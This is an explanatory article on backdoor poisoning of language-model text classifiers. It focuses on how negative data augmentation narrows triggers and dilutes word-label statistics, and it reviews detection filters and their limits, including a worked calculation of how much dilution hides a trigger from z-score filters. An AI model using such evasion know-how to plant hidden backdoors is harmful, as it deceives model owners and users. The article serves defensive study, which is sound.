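# Negative data augmentation in backdoor poisoning: why correctly labelled examples can make a backdoor harder to detect

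## What is a backdoor, and what traces does poisoned training data leave?

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a sentence or a small patch in the corner of an image. Without it, the model behaves as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data: they add a small number of doctored examples, and the model learns the backdoor during ordinary training. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the method to BadNets, an attack that Gu and colleagues published in 2017. They put a small patch on some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class.

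Data poisoning is older than backdoors. Earlier attackers mostly wanted to make a model, such as a spam filter, perform badly, and that damage shows up in the model's ordinary performance figures. A backdoor leaves those figures almost unchanged, so defenders have to look for other traces in the training data or the model. Some attacks also add negative examples, which contain the trigger or part of it but keep their correct label, and these may weaken the traces.

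### A film-review classifier with a backdoor

An attacker might want a film-review classifier to label every review containing a certain harmless sentence as positive, however damning the rest of the review is. Dai and Chen (2019) tested this attack on IMDB reviews in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*. They trained a small neural network on 10,000 reviews, half of them positive, and kept another 10,000 for testing. The trigger was a bland sentence any reviewer might write, and the attacker knew nothing about the network's design. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 100 doctored reviews for a training set of that size, around 95% of the attacks succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within 2% of an unpoisoned model's.

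The target label is the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present, here "positive". A poisoned example is a training example that contains the trigger and carries the target label. Dai and Chen made theirs by inserting the trigger sentence into negative reviews and switching the labels, so a careful reader could have spotted a negative review labelled "positive". Attackers can also poison correctly labelled examples by putting the trigger only into examples that already belong to the target class. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning and notes that it typically needs more poisoned examples.

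Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that receive the target label. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them, in slightly different notation, as:

clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

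attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ]

Here f is the model, x a test input with true label y, T the operation that inserts the trigger into x, and t the target label. The second formula is misleading if it includes inputs whose true label is already t. For example, if the target label is positive and half the test reviews are positive, a reasonably accurate classifier with no backdoor will label about half of the triggered reviews positive, giving a 50% success rate. Dai and Chen avoid this by counting a success only when the model assigns the target label to a triggered review from the other class.

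Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, took the same precaution and also reported how often an unpoisoned model makes the same mistakes. Their training set held 67,439 short passages from film reviews. As a baseline for a more elaborate attack, they added 50 poisoned examples (about 0.07% of the data) that openly contained the trigger phrase. For each of the three phrases they tried, the poisoned model classified all 100 negative test sentences containing the phrase as positive. Across all their poisoning experiments, ordinary accuracy fell by at most a tenth of a percentage point, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

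Nobody watching the accuracy figure would notice a change of that size. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that held-out test data cannot reveal a backdoor at all, because the backdoor stays dormant on inputs without the trigger, and only the attacker knows the trigger.

### What the defender can inspect

How much a defender can find out depends on what the attacker controlled, and the literature covers several quite different arrangements.

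Suppose the owner of the review classifier buys labelled reviews from a third party and trains the model in-house. The attacker can then alter some training examples and nothing else. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes this data-only case. The attacker may change the dataset in any way before releasing it but has no access to the model's architecture or loss function. The defender runs the training, has no additional samples to compare against, and does not know whether the data contain any poison. This is still the best position a defender can hope for, because they can read the reviews, count words, train a model and look at its activations, and probe the finished model for odd behaviour.

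The owner may instead pay someone else to do the training. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a victim who has a clean dataset and specifies the architecture but lacks the computing power, and a contractor who injects the backdoor during training. Rechecking the original reviews doesn't help in this case, because they are clean. The defender has the model and perhaps a little clean data. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), for example, assumes access to the model's parameters and a small reference dataset. A customer who reaches the model only through a supplier's interface can do little more than send inputs and look at the answers. The attacker, meanwhile, has many options besides doctoring examples. Abbasi and colleagues warn that tampering directly with a model's parameters may leave no clear signature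 in the training data.

This lack of access shaped TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that it concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little or nothing of the training data. Apart from some limited exploration, the programme's initial scope excluded searching datasets for poisoned examples.

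In a mixed case, the owner downloads a pretrained language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on reviews that the owner has carefully checked. If the downloaded model already contains the backdoor, checks of the fine-tuning data will correctly find nothing wrong, but they won't reveal the backdoor. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, calls data checks before training impractical in this case for this reason. The owner also can't count on fine-tuning to remove the backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats a backdoor's survival through clean fine-tuning as a separate threat. However, the defender can examine the model both before and after fine-tuning. The attacker's task is also harder, because the backdoor has to survive training that someone else controls.

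A claim that an attack "evades detection" therefore means little unless the reader knows which arrangement the experiment used. If the attacker supplied only data, the claim should mean that poisoned examples got past a defender who could have inspected them, in large enough numbers to plant the backdoor. If the attacker handed over a trained model, it means that the model passed inspection, possibly because the attacker trained it to pass that particular inspection. Such a result doesn't show that poisoned data alone would have been enough. If the attacker supplied a pretrained model, the backdoor must also still work after the victim fine-tunes it.

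*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker who controls the training can also use an attack that needs access only to the data, and a defender who has the data can also use a defence that needs only the finished model. The reverse does not hold in either case. For someone who screens training data, the worrying results are therefore those in which the attacker changed only the data.

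Few defences act before training, though. In Abad and colleagues' review, these make up less than 5% of defences, even together with hybrids, while nearly 60% work on the model after training and 33% work during training. The 5% figure somewhat understates work on finding poisoned examples, because the review classes at least one method that sorts training data by internal representation as a defence during training.

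### Four kinds of trace

Poisoned text may read oddly. Dai and Chen inserted their trigger sentence into reviews at random points, sometimes in the middle of another sentence. A language model can help detect such insertions because it tends to assign low probability to the words around them. In a harder variant by Wallace and colleagues, the poisoned text never mentions the trigger phrase. Checks for odd wording or for similarity to the misclassified inputs easily found about half of this poison, but finding 90% meant inspecting a large part of the training set.

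A word or phrase may also be too strongly associated with one label. A neutral remark about going to the cinema should appear in both positive and negative reviews. If half the reviews in a dataset are negative but all 100 that contain the remark are labelled "positive", chance is not a plausible explanation. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) measure this imbalance with a z-score, the number of standard errors between a label's frequency among examples containing the word and its frequency in the whole dataset.

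Poisoned examples may form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations, the vectors of activations it computes for each input before its final decision. A poisoned review's vector may be far from those of genuine positive reviews because the trigger, rather than praise, caused the network to classify it as positive. NIST notes that data filtering, including methods that look for such clusters, works better when poisoned examples make up a relatively large fraction of the data.

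The remaining trace is in the finished model. If one short phrase makes the model label almost any review "positive", a defender can search for short input changes with that effect and may recover the trigger or something close to it. Reese and colleagues judge that this kind of search was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though it takes a lot of computation.

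A defender needs only the dataset to look for odd wording and lopsided labels, but needs both the dataset and a model trained on it to look for clusters. Searching for a short input change requires only the model, so a defender who receives just a finished model can use only that search and statistical checks on the model's parameters. According to Reese and colleagues, those statistical checks lose much of their power on large architectures.

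None of the four is proof of an attack. "Masterpiece" is presumably tied to positive reviews too, and adding it to a lukewarm review may well change how the model classifies it. TrojAI's researchers repeatedly found the same problem in models that nobody had attacked. These models had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. NIST reports a more general result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Every detector therefore relies on some assumption about how the attacker works, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

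### Missed poison and discarded clean data

A filter for training data can let poison through, which is false acceptance, or discard clean data, which is false rejection. He and colleagues define the false acceptance rate as the percentage of poisoned examples that the filter fails to flag, and the false rejection rate as the percentage of clean examples that it flags. A stricter threshold usually catches more poison but also discards more clean data. He and colleagues consider false acceptance much the more serious error and tolerate extra false rejection to reduce it.

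In one experiment, they poisoned 20% of a film-review dataset of 67,349 sentences by inserting a trigger sentence. A filter based on links between words and labels caught all of the poison but also discarded 24.6% of the clean data, or roughly 13,000 sentences. A filter based on clusters missed 2.5% of the poison and discarded 14.6% of the clean data. On a dataset of offensive language with the same kind of trigger, the cluster filter missed all of the poison and discarded 29.9% of the clean data.

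At that level of poisoning, a false acceptance rate of 2.5% still leaves about 340 poisoned sentences in the film-review data. Wallace and colleagues needed only 50 to reach 100% attack success on essentially the same dataset. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models, triggers and target labels, but it suggests that the number of poisoned examples left over matters at least as much as the percentage removed.

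When poison is rare, false rejections can make up most of what a filter flags. In the earlier example of 10,000 clean reviews and 100 poisoned ones, a filter that catches all the poison but wrongly flags 10% of the clean data would flag 1,100 reviews, 1,000 of them clean. Someone checking them by hand would go through about ten clean reviews for each poisoned one. Without an attack, the same filter would still flag 1,000 reviews, so a defender who does not know whether the data are poisoned could not easily tell the two cases apart. Abad and colleagues found that most papers on defences do not discuss what the method does when there is no backdoor.

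## What are negative examples, and why were they first added to poisoned data?

A negative example is a correctly labelled training example that contains all or part of a backdoor's trigger. "Negative" doesn't refer to sentiment, so an enthusiastic film review correctly labelled "positive" can be a negative example. Attackers first used negative examples to stop backdoors from activating by accident. The early papers barely tested whether these examples also hide poisoned data from someone who inspects it.

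Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, called the technique negative data augmentation. They objected that researchers judged backdoors only by clean accuracy and attack success rate, although the system's operators and users might notice an attack once the model was in use. Operators can screen incoming text for out-of-place words, and users can notice that the system gets ordinary inputs wrong. A rare-word trigger is easy to screen for, but users are unlikely to type it by chance. A whole-sentence trigger reads naturally and gets past the screening, but users may innocently write something close to it.

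### Backdoors that go off by accident

To see how often this might happen, Yang and colleagues repeated Dai and Chen's attack on IMDB reviews, this time with BERT, a widely used pretrained language model. The trigger was a sentence about a trip to the cinema. When they inserted the full sentence into test reviews from outside the target class, the model assigned the target label to 95.97% of them. They then inserted shorter sentences made from parts of the trigger. The model assigned the target label to 94.41% of reviews when the shorter sentence kept the detail about who came along, 92.65% when it kept the detail about when the trip took place, and 39.59% when it kept the detail about where. An unpoisoned model assigned that label to between 5.77% and 6.90% of these reviews, whichever sentence they contained.

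The model had learned a much looser rule than the attacker intended, partly because every poisoned example contained the whole sentence. A model that reacted to any few words of the sentence would do as well on those examples as one that reacted only to the whole sentence. Only chance occurrences of those words elsewhere in the data could favour the stricter rule. Some fragments worked much better than others, however, with two further fragments scoring 80.31% and 12.31%.

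False activation is a nuisance for the attacker and can alert the defender to the backdoor. Someone who mentions a cinema trip in an honest review gets an absurd result, complains, and may prompt the operator to look into the model. Yang and colleagues say that people often write sentences like these in reviews, but they did not count how often, so it is unclear how many complaints to expect.

### The false triggered rate

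The false triggered rate is the share of inputs containing only a partial trigger that nevertheless receive the target label. In the notation used earlier for attack success rate, the rate for one fragment S is:

false triggered rate of S = Pr[ f(x + S) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

Here x + S is the test input with the fragment inserted. The rate for a whole trigger is the average over the fragments people might plausibly write.

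Yang and colleagues inserted each fragment into all test examples outside the target class instead of looking for examples that already contained it. A test set may contain very few natural occurrences of a given fragment, and comparing fragments would be unfair if each were tested on different reviews. They used five fragments per trigger. For the IMDB sentence, the average was 75.55% with three fragments and between 63.85% and 66.01% with five, seven or nine. The average is fairly stable with five or more fragments, but results vary widely between individual fragments, and the average depends on which fragments the researchers thought people would write.

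Like attack success rate, the false triggered rate includes the model's ordinary mistakes, so a rate of 6% on IMDB would be no worse than that of an unattacked model.

### How negative examples narrow the trigger

The remedy is to add correctly labelled training examples that contain fragments of the trigger. Yang and colleagues compare these examples to antidotes. A model that reacts to any few words of the trigger gets them wrong. Ordinary training reduces errors, so it pushes the model to react only to the whole trigger, which lets it get both the added and the poisoned examples right.

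The negative examples must come from every class. Suppose an attacker whose target label is "positive" adds a fragment only to unfavourable reviews, without changing their labels. All the reviews containing just the fragment would be labelled "negative", and the model might learn that the fragment means "negative". The attacker would then have accidentally planted a second backdoor, which makes the model classify favourable reviews containing the fragment as negative. Adding the fragment to both kinds of review prevents this because the fragment then doesn't help the model predict the label.

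The false triggered rate would not reveal this mistake, because it counts only inputs whose true label differs from the target label. An attack with the flaw might even score better. Yang and colleagues explain why both classes are necessary but report no experiment that leaves one out.

The idea was about a year old by then. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had wanted to use common words as triggers, but anyone might type such a word and set off the backdoor by accident. They therefore used compound triggers, made of several parts that must all be present. In most of their experiments, the parts were two ordinary words. Training on examples with both words wasn't enough, because a single word often still set off the backdoor. So they added correctly labelled sentences containing just one of the words, and called this negative training.

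They also compared the same attack with and without these sentences, so their paper gives clearer evidence that the sentences do what the attacker wants. In one experiment, the task was to recognise toxic comments, and the test inputs contained only one of the two trigger words. Without negative training, a system built on BERT classified 56% to 57% of these inputs correctly, and one built on XLNet, another pretrained language model, only 20% to 23%. With negative training, the BERT system classified 94% correctly and the XLNet system 98% to 99%. In these tests the victim trained only the classifier on top of the language model, but further training of the whole system made little difference to the results. The effect was similar in text generation with GPT-2, where prompts with one trigger word led to toxic output 55% to 66% of the time without negative training and 4% to 9% of the time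 with it.

Negative training did not always work so well. Zhang and colleagues also tried a trigger that should activate the backdoor only when exactly one of the two words is present. When the attacker wanted harmless comments classified as toxic, negative training raised accuracy on inputs that should not activate the backdoor from 10–17% to at least 98%. When the attacker wanted toxic comments classified as harmless, it raised accuracy on such inputs from 1% to only 44–46%. Some trigger rules are evidently harder for a model to learn than others, even with correctly labelled counterexamples in the data.

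### Other uses of correct labels, and other names

Clean-label poisoning also relies on correct labels, but it uses them to create the backdoor, by putting the trigger only into examples of the target class. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022) explain in *KALLIMA* that the simplest version tends to fail because the model can classify these examples from their original content without learning the trigger. They reworded the examples to make the original content harder to classify, which made the trigger more useful for classifying them.

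All clean-label poisoned examples have the target label, so each one strengthens the link between the trigger and that label. Negative examples come from all classes and weaken any link that a partial trigger would otherwise have with the target label. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart, because some negative examples contain the whole trigger, as in certain attacks on image classifiers. A favourable review that contains the full trigger and has the label "positive" might then be either kind. To find out which, the defender would have to look at the labels of the other reviews that contain the same trigger.

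Attackers may also leave clean originals in the data. An attacker who doctors an example usually replaces the original with the doctored version, but Chen, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Textual Backdoor Attacks Can Be More Harmful via Two Simple Tricks*, kept both. With 1% of a film-review dataset poisoned and a particular sentence structure as the trigger, this raised attack success on BERT from 51.59% to 60.48%. The training data then contained pairs of examples that differed mainly in the trigger and the label, which probably made the trigger easier for the model to pick out. The originals are correctly labelled but lack the trigger, so they are not negative examples. Keeping them also doesn't change the share of trigger-containing examples that have the target label, which a defender would examine when looking for lopsided labels. Keeping originals and adding negative examples are easy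 to confuse, since *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) lists both under data augmentation.

The phrase "negative data augmentation" has an unrelated meaning in generative modelling, where researchers use deliberately spoiled data, such as images with their pieces shuffled, to show a model what it should not produce. No trigger or attacker is involved. In backdoor research, negative examples are also called regularization samples, cover samples or negative poisoning samples.

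### What changed in the 2021 experiments

Yang and colleagues used a trigger made of three ordinary words in their own attack. The words could appear in any sentence, but the backdoor was meant to work only when all three were present. Each negative example contained two of the three. The table compares this attack with the older one, which used a fixed sentence. They used IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews for sentiment classification, and the Twitter and Jigsaw datasets for recognising toxic comments. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns give the results of a screening test on incoming text.

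| Dataset | Attack success, fixed sentence | Attack success, three words with negative examples | False triggered rate, fixed sentence | False triggered rate, three words with negative examples | Screening detects trigger, fixed sentence | Screening detects trigger, three words with negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.97 | 95.66 | 63.85 | 8.35 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Amazon | 99.50 | 99.98 | 55.23 | 4.11 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
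| Yelp | 98.54 | 97.18 | 72.02 | 5.50 | 0.01 | 6.68 |
| Twitter | 99.98 | 99.97 | 88.00 | 8.89 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Jigsaw | 99.49 | 98.50 | 99.23 | 10.27 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

False activation fell sharply on every dataset, and attack success hardly changed. On IMDB, little of the remaining 8.35% seems to come from the backdoor. On the three fragments where Yang and colleagues also tested an unpoisoned model, the rate averaged about 6.5% for that model and about 8.1% for the new attack. They give no such baseline for the other datasets, so it is unclear how much of Jigsaw's 10.27% is ordinary error. A version of the attack with four trigger words gave similar results.

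The new trigger was also more flexible. On IMDB, four differently worded sentences containing the three words each succeeded between 95.66% and 95.80% of the time. An operator looking for one repeated suspicious sentence in the inputs might therefore find nothing.

These figures do not measure the effect of negative examples alone, because the new attack also replaced the fixed sentence with separate words and changed the training procedure. The attacker started from a trained clean model and altered only the vectors that represent the trigger words. The with-and-without comparison by Zhang and colleagues makes it likely that the negative examples caused much of the difference, but Yang and colleagues report no version of their 2021 attack without negative examples, so the size of the contribution is unknown.

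The new backdoor was sometimes less durable. When the attacker planted it using Yelp reviews and the victim then fine-tuned the model on clean IMDB reviews, attack success dropped to 40.21%, while the fixed-sentence backdoor still worked 96.01% of the time. The new backdoor survived in the two other tests, with 94.23% success after a move from Amazon to IMDB and 99.94% after a move from Jigsaw to Twitter. Yang and colleagues suggest that the drop occurred because the Yelp data contain far fewer film reviews than the Amazon data, and because large models retain a fixed sentence more easily than several independent words. Both explanations are plausible, though the paper tests neither. If the second is right, making a trigger depend on separate words makes the backdoor somewhat less persistent.

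### Where the model's attention went

Yang and colleagues also examined attention scores, which describe how strongly a network draws on each word when it computes a vector. They looked at the scores for the vector that BERT uses for its final decision. In the model with the fixed-sentence backdoor, the trigger sentence received almost all of the attention. A fragment of the sentence on its own still received a large share, which is consistent with the high false triggered rate. In an unpoisoned model, the sentence received no special attention.

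With the new attack, the model's attention concentrated on just one of the three trigger words, and only when all three were present. If one or two were missing, the attention pattern looked like a clean model's. Yang and colleagues compare the other two words to catalysts that make the model focus on the third.

The maps suggest that the model had learned a combination, but they are illustrations from individual reviews. The researchers did not alter the attention to see whether the classification changed, so the maps can't establish that attention caused the behaviour. They propose that an operator could flag inputs with extremely lopsided attention, but they did not test this defence. It would also need an input that contains the complete trigger, since partial triggers left the pattern looking normal.

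### What the screening test measured

The 2021 paper's title describes its attack as stealthier, and the detection rates in the table are low. They come from a test based on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text and rises with odd wording. The test is a variant of ONION, a defence by Qi and colleagues. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), ONION examines the inputs a model receives in use. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the perplexity falls, because removing an out-of-place word should make the text easier to predict.

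Yang and colleagues derive a bound for a simple language model that predicts each word from the one before:

perplexity without w ≤ C × [ freq(w) / p(left, right) ]^(1/(m−1)) × (perplexity with w)^(m/(m−1))

Here w is the deleted word, m is the number of words in the text, and C is a constant close to 1. The term freq(w) is the word's frequency in the language model's training text, and p(left, right) is the probability of finding its two neighbours side by side. If a rare word sits between two words that normally go together, the fraction is tiny and deleting the word lowers the perplexity. A common word inserted at random between two such words can have a similar effect.

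The exponent 1/(m−1) shrinks as the text gets longer, so a single word affects perplexity less in a long review. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION fails on IMDB for this reason. The 2021 test avoids this problem by ranking the words and flagging the 10% whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity, however small the differences are. It caught 99.96% of rare-word triggers on IMDB. IMDB reviews average about 230 words, so the test flags about 23 words in each, including reviews with no trigger. The detection rate doesn't measure how this affects the clean reviews.

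Negative examples can't explain the low detection rates. The fixed-sentence attack had no negative examples and was already harder to detect than the new attack on all five datasets. On IMDB, the test found 0.04% of its triggers and 1.00% of the new attack's. The test uses only the incoming text and an outside language model, GPT-2, so the backdoored model's training data can't affect the score. Yang and colleagues also used the same trigger sentences for both attacks in testing. The small difference in detection may just reflect the scoring. The new attack counted as detected if one trigger word was flagged, while the fixed-sentence attack counted only if more than half of the sentence's words were. Newer results also vary widely between attacks. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), one attack on a news classifier succeeded between 26% and 50% of the time after ONION had cleaned the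 inputs, and another still succeeded every time.

A defender might have found the training data easier to screen than the inputs. In the poisoned and negative examples of 2021, the trigger words were at random positions, without a natural sentence around them. By the paper's reasoning, a perplexity test should work better against such insertions, but Yang and colleagues never ran the test on the training data. They assumed that the attacker trained the model and handed it over, so the victim would not have seen those examples.

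Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing detection by searching finished models for trigger words. They counted a search as successful if at least one real trigger word was among the ten nearest matches to any of its candidates. On BERT, for one kind of two-word trigger, the search succeeded against 75% of attacks that inserted the words at random and 19% of attacks that used natural sentences and negative training. The researchers attribute part of this drop to negative training. However, the success rate fell almost as much, from 75% to 25%, for single-word triggers, which have no partial form and so need no negative examples. The natural sentences may therefore account for most of the difference.

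Another of their tests mixes each input with a clean text and flags the input if the model's prediction remains unusually certain. Compound triggers had no advantage over single-word triggers in this test. On BERT, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs, it caught 5.5% of toxic comments with a single-word trigger but 59% and 71% of those with the two kinds of compound trigger. Results on XLNet were mixed.

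In these tests, too, the attacker had trained the language model. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version where the attacker only added poisoned data to the victim's fine-tuning of GPT-2. Triggered prompts produced toxic text about 88% of the time for two-word triggers, compared with 94% to 95% when the attacker supplied the model. This is evidence that an attacker who controls only the data can plant a compound trigger. For this version, Zhang and colleagues reported the attack's success and the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, but not how often a single trigger word set off the backdoor or whether a filter could have found the added examples.

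## How do negative examples weaken the link between a trigger word and a label?

A trigger word stands out in label counts because the poisoned examples always pair it with the target label. Negative examples put the word into correctly labelled texts, which moves its share of target labels back towards the dataset's average. The size of this shift can be calculated, and it is smaller than one might expect.

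### The z-score of a word

The share of a word's examples that have a given label is unreliable by itself, because a word that occurs only once always has a share of 0% or 100%. The z-score takes the number of occurrences into account:

z = (p̂ − p0) / sqrt( p0(1 − p0) / n )

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those examples that have the label, and p0 is the share we would expect if the word were unrelated to the label. The denominator is the standard error, which is the typical size of chance fluctuations in p̂. If half of all reviews are positive, a word that occurs in 100 reviews, 60 of them positive, has a z-score of 2. With the same share of positive reviews among 10,000, its z-score would be 20.

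Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed this test in *Competency Problems* to find dataset artefacts rather than attacks. Artefacts are accidental links between simple features and labels that let a model give the right answer without understanding the text. They argued that no single word should predict the label in a task that requires understanding language, since even "amazing" can appear in a scathing review. They therefore set p0 to the same value for every label, such as one third for a dataset with three labels. People who use the test against backdoors usually set p0 to the label's share of the whole training set.

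A dataset contains thousands of words, and some will get a high score by chance. Gardner and colleagues allowed for this by dividing a significance level of 1% by the number of words they tested, about 28,000, which gives a threshold score of about 5. Many words still exceeded it in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with no planted triggers. For one of the three labels, the two highest-scoring words were "for" and "to". Words this common need only a slight imbalance to get a high score. More data from the same source raises their scores further, because the imbalance stays while the standard error shrinks. A defender should therefore expect many words in a large, clean dataset to look suspicious.

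### What word counts catch

He et al. used the z-score to filter out poisoned data. They calculated it for every word and treated a word as a possible trigger if its score was at least about 18 standard deviations from the average score of all words. They then removed the training examples that contained these words.

They tested this on four datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), offensive tweets (OLID), news topics (AG News), and pairs of questions and possible answers (QNLI). In the main experiments, they poisoned 20% of each dataset. Some attacks inserted rare words or a fixed sentence. Another reworded the text to fit an unusual sentence structure, which served as the trigger. For this last attack, they also combined the word filter with one based on where words sit in a sentence's grammatical structure. All figures in the table are percentages.

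| Dataset | Inserted words or sentence: poison missed by word filter | Sentence structure: poison missed by word filter | Sentence structure: poison missed by combined filter | Sentence structure: attack success after combined filter | Same test inputs, unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 29.7 | 16.9 |
| OLID | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| AG News | 0.0 | 25.9 | 7.2 | 99.5 | 4.1 |
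| QNLI | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 3.9 |

The word filter caught all of the inserted poison. Even when the inserted words were common ones, attack success after filtering was below 10% on both datasets where He and colleagues tried this. They had not designed the filter for sentence-structure triggers, which have no fixed words, but it caught most of those too, presumably because certain words tend to appear in that structure.

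The exception was AG News, where the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time after the combined filter removed about 92% of the poison and 32.1% of the clean data. The remaining 7.2% of the poison amounts to roughly 1,550 examples, or about 2% of the filtered training set. The OLID figure is almost as high, but it overstates the backdoor's effect because an unpoisoned model makes the same mistake on 59.0% of these inputs. The rewording itself seems to confuse the model.

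The later paper *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the filter as protecting only against simple attacks, such as those that insert words. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) also reports good results against insertions and weaker ones against subtle triggers. The filter is weaker against these subtler triggers because they have no fixed words to count. A compound trigger with negative examples does have fixed words, so these results don't show how well the filter would work against it.

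Detection also depends on how much of the data is poisoned. A word that appears in all of the roughly 13,500 poisoned examples in SST-2 would have a z-score of around 100, which is hard to overlook. The original filter also did well at lower poisoning rates, though less consistently. With 1% of the data poisoned and a sentence structure as the trigger, it missed 0.4% of the poisoned examples on QNLI and 17.1% on SST-2.

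A much smaller attack might get past the filter without negative examples. Z-scores have a standard deviation of about 1 in data where words and labels are unrelated, and probably a larger one in real data, so a threshold of 18 standard deviations corresponds to a z-score of 18 or more. Wallace and colleagues' attack worked with 50 poisoned examples, which can give a word a z-score of at most about 7 when the labels are balanced.

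Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) set a far lower threshold in *BITE*. Their defence, DeBITE, calculates each word's z-score for every label and deletes the word from the training texts if its highest score is above 3. They tested it on a smaller version of SST-2 with 5% of the examples poisoned and all labels left correct. The hardest attack tied many ordinary words fairly weakly to the target label. DeBITE reduced its success rate from 66.2% to 56.7%, a better result than any of the five other defences achieved. It reduced the success rate of an attack using a sentence-structure trigger from 49.9% to 33.9%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by about one percentage point.

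*BFClass*, by Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), uses a pretrained network to mark the most out-of-place word in each training example. It then counts how often each word is marked in examples with the same label, and compares that count with the minimum a successful attack would need. In its own tests, which used only single-word triggers, BFClass found all the triggers and removed 95% of the poisoned examples with few false alarms. Because it uses a count instead of a share, correctly labelled examples would not cancel out the poisoned ones. But it marks only one word per example, so it could mark at most one part of a compound trigger each time.

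Li and colleagues found that fairly common words made the hardest triggers for a defender, because many clean examples also contain them. These examples weaken the word's link to the target label, much as negative examples would. They also make a single-word backdoor harder to plant, and the amount of poison needed for a successful attack rose roughly in line with the word's frequency.

### How far negative examples lower the score

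Suppose a word appears in k poisoned examples, all with the target label, and in m negative examples. If the labels of the negative examples match the dataset as a whole, a share p0 of them have the target label too. The word then appears in n = k + m examples, and the share with the target label is:

p̂ = (k + p0·m) / (k + m)

Subtracting p0 gives the departure from the average:

p̂ − p0 = k(1 − p0) / (k + m)

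Dividing by the standard error gives the z-score:

z = sqrt( k(1 − p0)/p0 ) × sqrt( k / (k + m) )

The first factor is the z-score without any negative examples. The second is the dilution, which depends only on the ratio of negative to poisoned examples. The table shows the results for 100 poisoned examples in a dataset where half the examples have the target label. It also includes the case where the attacker adds the trigger word only to negative examples with the other label. The values hold if the word occurs nowhere else and the added examples leave p0 unchanged.

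| Negative examples containing the word | Share with target label, balanced negative examples | z-score, balanced negative examples | Share with target label, negative examples all from the other class | z-score, negative examples all from the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 100 | 75% | 7.1 | 50% | 0 |
| 300 | 62.5% | 5 | 25% | −10 |
| 1,000 | 54.5% | 3.0 | 9.1% | −27 |

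Balanced negative examples lower the score slowly because they don't change the excess of target labels. The 100 poisoned examples contain 50 more target labels than chance would predict, and adding balanced examples only increases the chance variation in that count, which grows with the square root of n. An attacker therefore needs three negative examples per poisoned one to halve the score.

In this case, getting below DeBITE's threshold of 3 would take about ten negative examples per poisoned example. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the z-score starts at about 32, and reaching 3 would take about 110,000 negative examples, or 110 per poisoned example. Balanced dilution can therefore hide a small attack much more easily than a large one, and a small attack is already hard to find by counting.

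If all the negative examples have the other label, they cancel the surplus directly. The score reaches 0 when m = k(1 − p0)/p0, which is 100 here. Beyond that point, the word becomes associated with the other label. DeBITE would detect this because it checks every label, so an attacker couldn't keep adding such examples undetected.

### Why a compound trigger survives the dilution

The formula applies to any word, but the effect on the backdoor depends on whether that word is the whole trigger. If it is, and the z-score falls to 0, the training data contain 100 reviews that pair the trigger with the target label and 100 that pair it with the other label. The word alone no longer predicts the label, and a model that treated it as decisive would get half of these examples wrong. The attacker has hidden the link by largely removing it, although a model might still pick up other clues, such as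 where in a text the word appears.

With a compound trigger, the negative examples contain only some of the trigger words, so they don't contradict the poisoned examples and the model can fit both. They weaken the link between each word and the label without changing the link between the full combination and the label.

Yang and colleagues required partial triggers in examples from every class, because a model that saw them only in the other class could learn that a partial trigger means the other label. Using only the other class would lower the score with far fewer examples, while using every class limits the attacker to the slower, square-root dilution. An attacker who cared only about word counts might still use only the other class and accept the extra misclassifications.

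Zhang and colleagues used fairly few negative examples. For each sentence with both trigger words, they generated two correctly labelled sentences, each with just one of the words, so each word appeared in one negative example for every poisoned one. If the labels of those negative examples were balanced, the share of sentences containing each word that had the target label would fall from 100% to 75%, and the z-score would fall to about 71% of its original value.

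### What the 2021 ratios imply

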